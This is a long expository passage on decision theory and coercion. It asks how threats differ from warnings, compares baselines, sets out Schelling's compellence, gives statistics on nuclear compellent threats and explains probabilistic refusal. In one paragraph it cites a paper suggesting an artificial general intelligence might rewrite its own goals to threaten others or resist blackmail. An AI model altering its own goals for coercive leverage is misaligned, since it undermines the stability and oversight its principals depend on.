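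The responder in the ultimatum game also fails this criterion, since she rejects low offers only to get better ones. So the criterion counts as threats two of the policies that people most often want to defend, costly deterrence and holding out for a fair share. An agent that ignores all threats would have to disregard both. The only deterrents left are those the committer would prefer to carry out, which perfect deterrence theory also accepts.

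### Becoming someone who would do it anyway

A committer who fails the test can pass it by changing his own preferences. In the two games with the same payoffs, punishing lowers his payoff by 2. If he comes to enjoy revenge enough to add 3, he gains 1 by punishing, and his threat becomes a warning. This works equally well for the man defending his property and the man demanding money.

Schelling noticed the problem in a footnote. A committer often binds himself first and tells the target afterwards. By the time he speaks, he has changed his own incentives, so what he says is in effect a warning. Schelling lists several ways to do this:

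- The committer can make it more painful to back down, for example by arranging to look like a coward in public if he does. In the two games, any penalty above 2 is enough.
- He can hand the decision to someone who wants to punish. Extortionists employ thugs and sadists, and a government can give authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. Some people argued for giving nuclear weapons to European governments because the Soviets might doubt their resolve less than that of the United States.
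- He can remove the decision altogether, as the blackmailer does in Mechanical Blackmail when she starts a program that she cannot stop.

Delegation can be worth paying for. In one of Schelling's games, a player who decides for himself gets 1. If he irrevocably gives his move to a third party with different preferences, his opponent backs down, and he keeps 3 after paying the third party out of his winnings.

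People find it hard to acquire new tastes at will, but a machine might find it easier. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine with broadly human abilities or better, might rewrite its own goals to threaten others or resist blackmail more effectively. The change would influence other agents only if they could at least partly observe the new goals.

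If several agents change their own preferences like this, they can destroy each other. Suppose a proposer splitting $10 has made himself prefer no deal to giving away more than $1, and a responder has made herself prefer no deal to accepting less than $9. Each can truthfully say that this is what they want, but they end up with nothing every time they play.

### Asking where the preference came from

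Defenders of the criterion reply that it must also take earlier decisions into account. On their repaired version, a conditional harm is still a threat if the committer would do it only because of a preference, an agent or a machine that somebody created to influence targets. A man who made himself cruel so that people would pay him therefore makes threats, while a man who was born cruel gives warnings. The blackmailer's program is also a threat, because she would not have written it if nobody ever paid.

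The usual illustration is a boulder rolling towards a car. If it came loose by itself, the driver should swerve. Boulders do not fall more often on roads where drivers swerve, so refusing to swerve would gain her nothing. The same is true of a charging animal that cannot predict what she will do. But suppose somebody pushes boulders down the hill because drivers swerve into his field and have to pay him to tow them out. If he can foresee that she would drive straight on, he will not push one. Defenders of the repaired criterion therefore say she should not swerve for his boulders.

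The advice to drive on sounds absurd when the boulder is on its way. As with the blackmail letter, it makes sense only if the man would almost never push a boulder at a driver who was going to drive on.

The repair deals with the thug, the program and the deliberately acquired taste for revenge. It also rules out the committer's best hope of saving deterrence. If the Americans had built a machine to retaliate automatically for the loss of West Berlin, it would have been as much a threat as an order from the president, because they would have built it to influence the Soviets.

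Many preferences are harder to classify. Nobody designed human anger, for example, but it probably survived partly because people think twice before provoking someone who will hit back. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game rejects $1 because the offer makes her furious. If a preference fails the repaired test only when someone created it on purpose, her anger passes and her rejection is not a threat. The same goes for the anger of a robber who cannot bear to hear "no". But if a preference fails whenever it exists because of its influence on others, including through evolution, then most revenge is a threat.

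It is even harder to tell whether an institution would do the harm anyway. A criminal court may exist because a king wanted to frighten his subjects, victims wanted revenge and neighbours wanted dangerous men locked up. A judge today may sentence a thief simply because the law requires it. She would do so even if the sentence deterred no one, but the legislature might then shorten it. In that case, what keeps the punishment in place matters more than why someone introduced it.

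An agent cannot decide whether to ignore a danger just by asking whether someone created it to influence people. For example, an army may have mined a field to frighten another army away from a border, in a war that ended long ago. A farmer who now wants to cross the field should still walk round it, because the army did not lay the mines expecting people like him to avoid them.

A threat-ignoring agent needs to know whether the harm would be less likely if her decision procedure returned "refuse". The history of a preference is evidence about this, and usually good evidence when one person has changed himself to exploit another. For anger, the history suggests that an ordinary person should treat other people's tempers as fixed, since her refusal today cannot change how their ancestors evolved. An FDT agent might hesitate to do so if she thought those ancestors had faced targets who reasoned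 as she does. She would need the map $G$ to settle the question, so the repaired criterion also faces the main unsolved problem of FDT.

### What the target can see

To apply even the simple criterion, a target has to know what the committer would lose by doing the harm and what else he would gain from it. To apply the repaired criterion, she must also know how he came to want it, who built any machine involved, and what they expected from people like her. Agents that can read each other's source code may be able to find this out, but most targets know only what the committer says he will do.

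The threatener has good reason to mislead his target. Schelling notes that someone making a threat can pretend that carrying it out would do him little harm, or that he mistakenly believes this. He can also pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore the harm to himself, though this is easiest for people who really do. According to President Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman, whom Schiller quotes, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism and that "We can't restrain him when he's angry". Anger that Nixon feigned to influence Hanoi would count as a threat on the repaired criterion, but to Hanoi it would have looked the same as real anger.

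People often disguise threats in everyday life too. In another of Schiller's examples, a parent who does not want to go to the cinema tells a child that there may be no time for ice cream if they go. This sounds like a fact about the schedule, which the child cannot check. A friend who has been outvoted on which film to see may say he is going home. If the others accuse him of threatening them, he can claim he has just remembered leaving the oven on.

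A target could try to avoid the question by making herself impossible to reach. Schelling suggests that soldiers facing a riot should behave as if no messages were getting through, so that nobody in the crowd tries to intimidate them. But a target who cannot hear threats cannot hear warnings either. And if the committer wrongly thinks she has heard him, he may bind himself and then have to carry out the harm.

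Some defenders advise a target who knows nothing about the committer's payoffs simply to refuse. Whether this is wise depends on how often such harms turn out to be warnings. Return to the driver, and suppose that she cannot tell natural boulders from pushed ones. Swerving costs her $1,000 and a collision would cost her $1,000,000. Let $w$ be the share of natural boulders among those she would meet if she always swerved. Assume, to make refusal look as good as possible, that nobody ever pushes a boulder at a driver who will not swerve. For each boulder she would otherwise have met, driving on then costs her an average of $w \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars, so it is the better policy only when

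$$w < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Refusing would make sense only if fewer than one boulder in a thousand were natural. In general, a target who cannot tell threats from warnings should refuse only if the share of warnings is below $D/H$, the loss from complying divided by the harm. If a gangster demands $400 and says he will otherwise do $500 of damage, his target can refuse unless she is more than 80% sure that he would do it anyway. When the harm is enormous compared with the demand, she should comply even if there is only a small chance that the harm would be done anyway.

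This restores some of the deterrence that the criterion took from the Americans. If a nuclear war was a thousand times worse for the Soviet leaders than doing without West Berlin, they should have left the city alone unless they were more than 99.9% sure that the American commitment was only a threat. They could hardly have been that sure about a foreign president's motives. But the Americans could not be sure of Khrushchev's motives either when he told them that firing a shot over access to Berlin would mean war. If nuclear war was also a thousand times worse for them than losing the city, then by the same calculation they should have given it up.

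## Whether the target is made worse off, and compared with what

A second possible criterion is what happens to a target who complies. An extortionate threat leaves her worse off than her *baseline*, the situation with which her outcome is compared, while a deterrence commitment leaves her at it. For example, a traveller who obeys a robber loses her money, but a would-be thief who obeys the law keeps everything he already had. The target can apply this criterion without knowing what the committer wants or how he came to want it.

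Let $n$ be the value of the baseline to the target, $a$ the value of complying, and $b$ the value of refusing. If someone offers her a trade, refusing leaves her at the baseline and complying makes her better off, so $a > b = n$. A deterrent leaves her at the baseline if she complies and makes her worse off if she refuses, so $a = n > b$. An extortionate threat makes her worse off even if she complies, and worse still if she refuses, so $n > a > b$. The two games with the same payoffs fit these patterns only if both sides agree on the target's baseline.

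Philosophers who study coercion have the same problem. A passer-by who hands a robber her wallet may have expected to keep it, wanted to keep it or had a right to keep it, and any of these could be the baseline. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, theories that focus on the victim need a baseline to tell coercion from an offer. A bookseller who charges a desperate collector a high price for a first edition of *On Liberty* is only making an offer. All three baselines give the same answer in the robbery, but they differ in harder cases.

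### The status quo

The simplest baseline is what the target has when the committer announces the harm. On this baseline, the robber is an extortionist, prison is a deterrent for anyone who has not yet stolen, and the American commitment over West Berlin was a deterrent because the Soviets did not hold the city. The bank is harder to classify, because paying an instalment leaves the borrower with less money than he had just before. That makes the bank look like an extortionist unless the baseline is set before the loan.

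The choice of baseline date causes worse trouble when someone has just taken something. Suppose a man steals a car at night and announces in the morning that he will shoot anyone who tries to take it back. If the baseline is that morning, when he already has the car, his threat counts as deterrence, and the owner's threat to have him jailed unless he returns it counts as extortion. An agent that used this baseline to decide which commitments to respect would encourage others to seize things first and then deter it from taking them back.

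*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) uses a baseline of this kind to sort historical cases. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a small island (Imia in Greek, Kardak in Turkish), and each warned the other to drop its claim. Because each country planted its flag before issuing its warning, Sechser treats the warnings as attempts to preserve a new status quo. He says his rule implies no judgement about rightful ownership. This is reasonable for a researcher who needs to code cases consistently, but a target deciding what to resist can't ignore how the committer got what he is defending.

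Moving the baseline back to the evening before the theft gives the right answer about the car. But we can know that this is the right date only if we already know that the man stole the car and didn't reclaim it from an earlier thief.

### What would normally happen

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick called a proposal a threat if it makes the consequences of the target's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events. Car owners normally keep their cars and borrowers normally repay their loans, so this baseline gives the right result in the cases of the thief and the bank.

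*Coercion* (2026), a university handout, reports an objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they had come to expect, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

Nozick described a harder case. An owner beats his slave every day, whatever the slave does. Today he says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave now does a certain task. Compared with what normally happens, the owner is offering an improvement. But morality requires him not to beat or own anyone, and compared with that, he is making a threat. Nozick's solution was to compare the proposal with whichever of these two courses of events the target prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

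This solution does not work for deterrents. Suppose the police have ignored burglary for years, and a new chief announces that she will arrest burglars. A burglar prefers the normal course, in which nobody arrests him, to the morally required one, in which he does not steal. If his preference determines the baseline, the chief is threatening him. Targets of deterrence usually prefer a baseline on which they get what they want, so many ordinary deterrents would count as threats if Nozick's rule were applied generally.

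Even in the slave's case, calling the proposal a threat does not show that he should refuse. If the owner would have beaten him tomorrow without making the proposal, doing the task spares him a beating. He has a decision-theoretic reason to refuse only if the owner beats slaves to make them work for relief, and would beat them less if he expected them to refuse. Philosophers of coercion often want to know whether someone acted freely or is to blame for what he did, but a slave might be coerced and still be wise to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a book on the subject in 1987, thought several baselines useful, and that the right one depends on what is at issue.

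### What the target is entitled to

Wertheimer and several others used a moral baseline, comparing the target's outcome with what the target has a right to. The slave has a right not to be beaten, so his owner is threatening him. The merchant's customers have no right to last year's prices, and the burglar has no right to other people's property. The baseline also explains why people disagree about some cases. If a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, he is making an offer if he has no duty to help and a threat if he does.

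It can also justify pressuring people to change their behavior. During the civil rights movement, activists boycotted businesses that refused to serve black customers on equal terms. The boycotts look like extortion if the baseline is how those businesses had always operated. But if a shopkeeper had no right to discriminate, ending the discrimination left him with everything he was entitled to.

This baseline fails when someone enforces a real entitlement by threatening an outrageous harm. Suppose a woman owes $500 and has the money but refuses to pay, and her creditor threatens to break her legs unless she does. She isn't entitled to keep the $500, so paying leaves her at her baseline, and the criterion classifies the threat as a deterrent, although most people would call it extortion.

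The debtor's right to unbroken legs is not enough to explain why the creditor's threat is wrong, because a thief normally has a right to his liberty too, and the state takes it away if he steals. A theory that permits prison but condemns the creditor needs rules about which harms may be used to enforce which rights, and who may inflict them. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) adds such a condition, arguing that only someone with the proper authority, who follows accepted procedures, can justifiably threaten physical harm. With these rules, the theory needs most of a legal system, and the comparison with the target's baseline is only a small part of it.

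### What would have happened without the committer

Frankfurt preferred what the handout calls a "subtraction baseline", which is how the target would have fared without the committer's own contribution. This baseline needs no theory of rights. One can subtract the contribution by imagining either that the committer never existed or that he existed but did not make this commitment.

Comparing the target's position with what it would have been if the committer had never existed gives attractive results in commercial cases, because it separates trade from extortion. An honest insurer leaves a householder better off, since it covers her against a risk of fire that it did not create. If she instead meets a gang that sets fire to houses and sells protection, she is worse off and, on this view, has good reason to wish she had never met it.

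But comparing the target's position with what it would have been if the threatener had never existed can misclassify defence as extortion. Suppose a farmer clears and plants an unclaimed field that his neighbour was about to take, then says he will fight anyone who tries to drive him off. If she stays away, she goes without a field she would have had if he had never been born, so by this comparison his threat is extortion. Hers would be too if she had arrived first and made the same threat. Any competitor leaves his rivals worse off than they would have been without him, and defending what he got first does not make him an extortionist.

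This baseline also leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose a man saves a traveller from drowning and robs her the next day. She would have died without him, so even after handing over her money she is better off than if he had never existed. By this baseline, then, the robbery doesn't make her worse off.

If we imagine only that he did not threaten her today, the robbery counts as extortion again, but so does every deterrent that works, unless the target would have regretted the attack for some other reason. A deterrent that works stops the target from taking something she would otherwise have taken. Without the farmer's commitment to fight, the neighbour would have had the field, and without the American commitment, the Soviets in the idealised case would have had West Berlin.

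Attempts to define blackmail formally run into the same difficulty. In one model, the committer chooses between letting a *default* happen and making a threat. If he makes a threat, the target surrenders or resists, and if she resists, he carries out the threat or backs down. The threat is extortion if carrying it out leaves her worse off than the default and he made it only to get her to surrender. A customer who says he will walk away from a sale does not meet the first condition, because walking away only returns the seller to the default.

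Under these conditions, the idealised American commitment counts as extortion, because nuclear war was worse for the Soviets than any plausible default. Exempting it would require adding a condition that surrendering must also leave the target worse off than the default. That condition is the second criterion again, and it still requires choosing a default. Defenders of the model accept that in practice people take their defaults largely from social norms. They argue that it matters more for everyone to know the default than for it to be exactly right, because people can adjust to a known default.

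A more ambitious proposal defines the default as what the committer would do if he thought the target could not respond to incentives. *Semi Open Thread Blackmail*, an online discussion, gives the example of a seller who threatens to paint a customer's car green, which he would have no motive to do if the customer were a rock. Another participant replies that defining the rock is much like defining the status quo. Assuming that the target cannot respond to incentives does not settle what it would do, as the Berlin case shows. If the Soviet Union were a rock that stayed where it was, its default would be doing without West Berlin, and a successful American deterrent would leave it at that default. If it were a rock rolling towards the city, its default would be having the city, and the same deterrent would make it worse off.

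### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling drew a related distinction without claiming that it separated legitimate from illegitimate threats. *Deterrence* aims to keep an adversary from starting something. *Compellence*, a word he coined, aims to make an adversary do something, such as give up territory or change a policy. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* sets out how he thought they differed:

- *Initiative.* A driver who parks across a road has deterred other cars, and the decision to collide is theirs. With compellence the committer has to act first, or at least bind himself to act if nothing changes.
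- *Timing.* A deterrent can stay in force indefinitely. A compellent demand has to be definite about when the target must act, as well as what she must do and how much of it is enough. Otherwise she can keep putting it off.
- *Assurance.* The committer must be able to stop or reverse the harm when the target complies, and she must believe that he will.

The need for assurance follows from the target's choice. As before, $D$ is what complying costs her, $H$ is the harm and $r$ is her estimate of the chance that she suffers it if she defies. Let $s$ be her estimate of the chance that she suffers it even if she complies. Complying is better when

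$$D + sH < rH, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad (r-s)H > D.$$

Suppose a robber's victim values avoiding injury at $5,000 and thinks there is a 90% chance he will hurt her if she refuses. If he never hurts people who pay, she should pay up to $4,500. If he hurts 80% of them, she should pay no more than $500. Making the threat more certain does not help him if it also makes her think he will hurt her whatever she does.

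If the target refrains from attacking, the committer only has to keep leaving her alone. Compellence needs a stronger assurance, because a committer who has won one concession may demand another. After the First World War, Britain and France made repeated demands on Germany over reparations, each with a new threat of force, so Sechser counts them as separate episodes. Some committers want the target to refuse. In July 1914, Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would reject their ultimatum and give them a public justification for war.

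The effect of official assurances is less clear. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, used more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue compellent threats and mobilisations by American presidents since 1970, and its results cast doubt on existing theories of assurance. These results are consistent with the inequality, since a president's promise may do little to change $s$.

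Whether a threat is deterrent or compellent doesn't determine whether it is legitimate or extortionate. A gangster who warns a witness not to testify is practising deterrence, because he wants to keep her from starting something. When the United States and its allies demanded in 1990 that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait, that was compellence, although they were trying to reverse an invasion. If targets heeded deterrent threats and ignored compellent ones, the witness would stay silent, and an invader would keep whatever he had taken quickly enough.

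### Whose status quo in Berlin

In Schelling's terms, the Soviet ultimatum of 1958 over West Berlin was compellence, while the American commitment to the city was deterrence, because Western troops were already there. If both sides had respected deterrent threats and ignored compellent ones, the Soviets would have left the city alone and the Americans would have stayed.

A Soviet leader could have chosen an earlier baseline, May 1945, when Soviet troops captured all of Berlin. The Western garrisons did not arrive until July, so on this baseline their presence was the change, and the Americans were threatening war to make Moscow accept it. The other baselines do not settle the matter either. By 1958 the garrisons had been there for thirteen years and everyone expected them to stay, but Eisenhower claimed a right to keep them there, while the Soviet ultimatum assumed that the right could end.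 If the United States had never existed, the Soviets would probably have kept the city, so the American commitment is extortion on that baseline, the same one that defeats the farmer.

Political scientists have had the same argument about other crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, whose criticism Sechser recounts, objected to an earlier dataset that classified American threats against China in the 1950s as deterrence. The Americans thought they were defending Taiwan, but according to Lebow and Stein, the Chinese government thought the Americans were forcing it to accept an "otherwise unnatural division of its country". Lebow and Stein also classified as compellence the American threat in 1903 to defend newly independent Panama against a Colombian invasion, because it forced Colombia to recognise Panama's independence. Filippidou writes more generally in *Deterrence* that the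 side receiving a threat disagrees with the side making it about what is defensive and what is offensive.

### How often compellent threats succeed

Researchers have long thought that compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser lists several explanations: the committer has to make the first move, giving in may invite further demands, complying in public is humiliating, and people mind losing something they have more than they mind failing to gain something new. If these explanations are right, the baseline affects behaviour even when nobody can say which baseline is correct.

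Sechser collected 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which at least one state threatened military force unless another changed the status quo "in some material way". He required an explicit demand and left out threats between countries already at war or against non-state groups. He also left out China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed. The target complied with the main substance of the demands in 87 episodes, or 41%.

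In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the same data to ask whether nuclear weapons help states compel others. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the state making the threat used no military force. By this stricter rule, about 30% of the threats succeeded. Sechser had earlier counted the Soviet threat against Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a success, but he and Fuhrmann counted it as a failure because Czechoslovakia complied only after minor fighting.

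| Study and comparison | What counts as success | With the nuclear advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser: only the challenger has nuclear weapons | Full compliance | 6 of 33 (18%) | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann: the challenger has nuclear weapons | Full compliance without force | 20% | 32% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann: only the challenger has nuclear weapons | Full compliance without force | 16% | 33% |

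Sechser and Fuhrmann list ten successes and 41 failures by nuclear challengers. They count each pair of states separately, so the ten successes come from only seven crises. For example, the joint demand by Britain, France and the United States in 1994 that the Bosnian Serbs withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo counts as three successes. After allowing for conventional military power, the stakes and other factors, they found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. They conclude that nuclear weapons do not help with compellence, which is a weaker claim than that the weapons hinder it.

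Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are useful for destroying things but of little use for seizing them, and that a state that used them would lose more than it could gain from most demands. A state has more reason to use them when its survival is at stake, so they think nuclear threats can be credible in self-defence. That would not have made American threats over Berlin much more credible, because America's own survival was not at stake.

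Critics object mainly to comparing success rates across threats that states chose to make, because nuclear states may make more difficult demands and so fail more often even though their weapons help them. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, which they treat as high-stakes issues, compared with 72% for other challengers. Many of the failures involved demands that the target would have lost little by meeting, such as the demand that North Korea release the captured American ship *Pueblo*. A statistical model of both the decision to threaten and the outcome gave similar results.

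These checks do not fully answer the objection, because demands for territory can differ greatly in size. Suppose strong states demand 90% of a disputed territory, weak states demand 30%, and each group succeeds half the time. The success rates are equal, but strong states gain 45% on average and weak states 15%.

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that the debate has neglected how states choose whether to enter a crisis. When both sides could have stayed out, those that enter tend to be evenly matched, and the outcome depends on what they signal during the crisis. Nuclear superiority should matter more when a threat surprises the target. In an earlier working paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time.

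In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley raises two further objections. Ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which may distort the comparison. The results may also depend on arbitrary decisions about which state to call the challenger. His example is the Cuban missile crisis, which Sechser and Fuhrmann code as a successful American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. But someone who took the summer before the missiles arrived as the status quo could call the Soviet Union the challenger and the United States the defender.

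The data contain no deterrent threats, so they cannot show directly that compellence is harder. Sechser does find one suggestive contrast. Several studies found that military strength makes deterrence more likely to succeed, but compellent threats succeeded in 36% of cases when the challenger spent more on its military than the target, and in 60% when it did not. Selection could also explain this contrast. The data are also of little use for studying extortion in particular, because they group Japan's demands on China in the 1930s with Britain's demand in 1982 that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands.

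### Entitlements for agents with any goals

The legal and moral baseline gave better answers than the others in several cases, but decision theory doesn't seem able to use it. An agent that wants only to collect stamps doesn't care who has a right to a field. A theory that requires this agent to respect legitimate deterrents and refuse illegitimate threats needs a reason why legitimacy should matter to the agent.

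The stamp collector can still treat entitlements as facts about other agents. It can use a land register to predict who is likely to resist if it takes a field, and whom the courts and the neighbours are likely to support, without believing that anyone deserves the land.

Agents with very different goals may also want a shared rule for avoiding fights. Suppose two agents repeatedly come across unclaimed fields, which one wants for growing wheat and the other for storing stamps. A field is worth 10 to either agent, and each is equally likely to arrive first. If both insist on having it, they fight and each loses 20. If the first to arrive always keeps the field and the other leaves it alone, each averages 5 per field.

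This also lets them compare baselines without appealing to justice. A good rule should refer to something both can observe and should not reward them for spending resources just to improve their claims. Both can easily see who holds the field now, but a rule that protected every current holder would reward seizure. They usually can't observe what would have happened had the other agent never existed. A record of who arrived first, or of later sales, meets both requirements better.

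However, a rule that avoids fights need not be fair. A society could keep a register of slaves as well as fields, and under its rule the slave owner's proposal would count as a generous offer. The slave might comply because resistance was hopeless, but he would have no reason to accept the rule as his baseline. An agent strong enough to take every field easily would also lose by accepting the first-arrival rule. So the stamp collector can have good reason to respect an established entitlement, but that depends on what it gets under the rule and what others will do if it breaks the rule.

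In Berlin, the closest thing to a land register was the set of agreements the Soviet and Western governments had signed at the end of the war. In 1958 the governments disagreed about whether those agreements still gave Western troops the right to stay.

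## Refusing just often enough to make unfair demands unprofitable

Both criteria so far require the target to work out what kind of conditional harm she faces. Under *probabilistic refusal*, she asks only whether the committer would end up with more than his fair share if she gave in. If he would, she sometimes gives in, but she refuses just often enough that he doesn't gain by making the demand.

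### From fair shares to probabilities

The idea began with bargaining between agents who disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth if the other cooperates in all four. That would give it 14 and leave the other with 9. The other program would gain by accepting, since 9 is more than the 8 it would get if both always defected, but nobody would offer 12 to a program that was willing to take 9.

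Rejecting everything below 12 can also rule out deals that would benefit both programs, because the other program may have a genuinely different idea of fairness, in which it gets 13 and its partner 11. Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would under the fair one. A program that considers 12 each fair can therefore accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both get more than 8, and the other program gains nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalised this by giving each player a set of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative.

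A commenter on the 2013 post suggested that the program instead accept the 11–13 split with 80% probability and otherwise defect in every round. The other program then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the fair deal. Someone else pointed out that the program could accept slightly less often, so that the other program gets a little less than 12.

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies this to the division of $10. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If she rejected every lower offer, two people whose ideas of fairness differed by one cent would both get nothing. But a proposer who knew that she accepted every lower offer would never offer $5. So she accepts an offer of $4 with 83% probability. The proposer then averages 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than the $5 he would be certain to get by offering $5, and she averages $3.32.

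In Yudkowsky's online novel *Planecrash*, older children teach younger ones the same rule. In the passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a rejection is explicitly not retaliation, because a low offer may be an honest mistake. Defenders of the policy of ignoring threats have since extended the rule from unfair offers to threats in general.

### The formula

Let $F$ be the committer's payoff under the fair outcome, $G$ his payoff if the target gives in, and $D$ his payoff if she refuses. If she gives in with probability $p$, making the demand leaves him worse off than the fair outcome when

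$$pG + (1-p)D < F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{F-D}{G-D},$$

provided that $G$ is greater than $D$. She gives in with a probability just below this limit. If $G$ is no greater than $F$, he is asking for no more than his fair share, and she always agrees.

| Case | $F$ | $G$ | $D$ | Limit on giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer of $4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Ultimatum game, offer of $1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5/9, or 56% |
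| Chicken | 2 | 5 | −100 | 102/105, or 97% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,000/1,001, or 99.9% |

In this version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be fair and give each driver an average of 2. If one driver throws out his steering wheel instead, the other swerves 97% of the time. The driver without a wheel then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than he would get from the coin toss.

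The robber's break-even point also limits how often the traveller can pay without making threats profitable. The robber stands to gain $500 or lose $4,500, so he needs a better than 90% chance of payment. A traveller known to pay 89% of the time is therefore not worth threatening.

The rule does better than flat refusal when the committer makes a mistake. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target who always refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer sends her a letter by mistake. If she pays about 999 times in 1,000, the same mistake costs her about $2,000 on average. This weakens Schwarz's objection that people who refuse blackmail are ruined once a letter arrives. But the die will occasionally land on refusal, and the target will then have to accept ruin to avoid paying $1,000, which Schwarz would find as absurd as before.

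The blackmailer must also be unable to predict the die roll. In the original story her predictions are perfect. If she could foresee each roll, she would send letters only when the target was going to pay. The target would then have to go back to refusing every time.

### Why it doesn't matter who committed first

The formula doesn't depend on who committed first. Suppose a proposer announces before the game that he will offer $4 whatever happens. The responder still accepts just under five times in six, as she would have without the announcement, so he gains nothing by making it. If it had persuaded her to accept, he would have earned an extra dollar.

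A proposer can use the same rule. If the responder has committed to rejecting anything below $9, a CDT proposer gives her $9. Yudkowsky suggests offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so that she averages $4.50, less than the $5 she would get from an even split. Neither player can then gain by hurrying to commit first. But he admits that nobody has derived this solution from a formal version of logical decision theory.

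The rule discourages a committer only if he can see the target's policy and would respond to it. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who fixed his offer before he knew whom he would be playing. The responder's policy can't change his offer, but under the rule she still refuses with some probability. A committer may not respond for several reasons, such as having a similar policy of his own.

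Yudkowsky also excludes natural features of the environment. If a field yields less grain than the farmer thinks fair, he should not leave part of the harvest to rot. But if somebody designed a robot to reject every offer below $9, the proposer should offer $9 no more than 55% of the time. So the target still has to know whether somebody shaped what she faces in order to influence her, the question that made boulders and inherited anger hard to classify.

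### What the target has to know and show

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's attempt to use the rule at work. Before a performance review, the author told their boss how likely they were to stay with the company after each outcome: 100% for the highest rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% for an improvement plan. The author received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and so stayed.

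The boss did not see the roll. The author had offered a way to verify it, but the company thought this unnecessary. Opponents would need verification, because a target who rolls in private can ignore a result she dislikes, and a committer who suspects this will expect her to give in every time. Even if she rolls honestly, she still has to act on the result when refusing will only hurt her, much as a committer has to retaliate after deterrence has failed.

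She also needs to know the committer's payoffs. Suppose the other driver in Chicken would lose only 20 in a crash. The correct limit on how often she swerves is then 22/25, or 88%. If she believes he would lose 100 and swerves 97% of the time, he averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 20 = 4.25, more than twice his fair share. This rule rewards a committer for exaggerating how much carrying out his threat would hurt him, because the target then gives in more often. Committers usually want to look as though it would hardly hurt them.

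If she knows nothing about his payoffs, she cannot work out a limit, and she is in the same position as the driver who could not tell natural boulders from pushed ones.

### Harms that cost the committer nothing

If $D$ is equal to or greater than $F$, the limit is zero or negative, and the committer gains whenever the probability of giving in is above zero. Suppose a gangster demands $400 from a shopkeeper and enjoys burning down shops just enough to make up for the risk. Then $F$ and $D$ are both 0. If the shopkeeper pays one time in a thousand, the gangster gains an average of 40 cents per demand. To remove that gain, she has to refuse every time, and even then he loses nothing by making the demand.

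If he enjoys burning shops more than this, $D$ is above $F$. He then does better than the fair outcome even when she always refuses, so her refusal doesn't discourage him. If paying would stop him, she should compare the cost of paying with the loss of the shop, as she would when deciding whether to protect it against a storm. Comparing $D$ with $F$ is much the same as asking whether the committer would do the harm anyway, a question the rule was meant to avoid.

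Threats that would cost little to carry out are nearly as hard to discourage. If hurting the traveller would cost the robber only $5, the traveller has to refuse more than 99% of the time to make the threat unprofitable. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* argues that states' compellent threats are likewise more effective when the challenger would lose little by carrying them out.

$D$ can also exceed $F$ when a committer has a good alternative. Suppose a car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to a buyer, so the buyer thinks $6,500 is a fair price. The owner asks her for $7,500, and somebody else would pay him $7,000. She cannot make his demand unprofitable by refusing, because he would then sell to the other buyer for more than $6,500. Her fair price was wrong because it ignored that other buyer. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that the calculation must include the other side's costs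 and opportunities.

A similar difficulty arises when the proposer can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose he offers $1, which the responder accepts with probability 5/9, and then offers $5 if she refuses. He averages 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or about $7.22. Because he can fall back on the fair split, $D$ is 5 rather than 0, and the limit on her probability of accepting the $1 is zero. She should reject every unfair offer before his last and randomize only on that one, but she may not know which offer is his last. If she ignores all later offers, she will also miss those he improves for honest reasons, such as learning that the goods are worth more than he thought.

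### Berlin and the choice of a fair outcome

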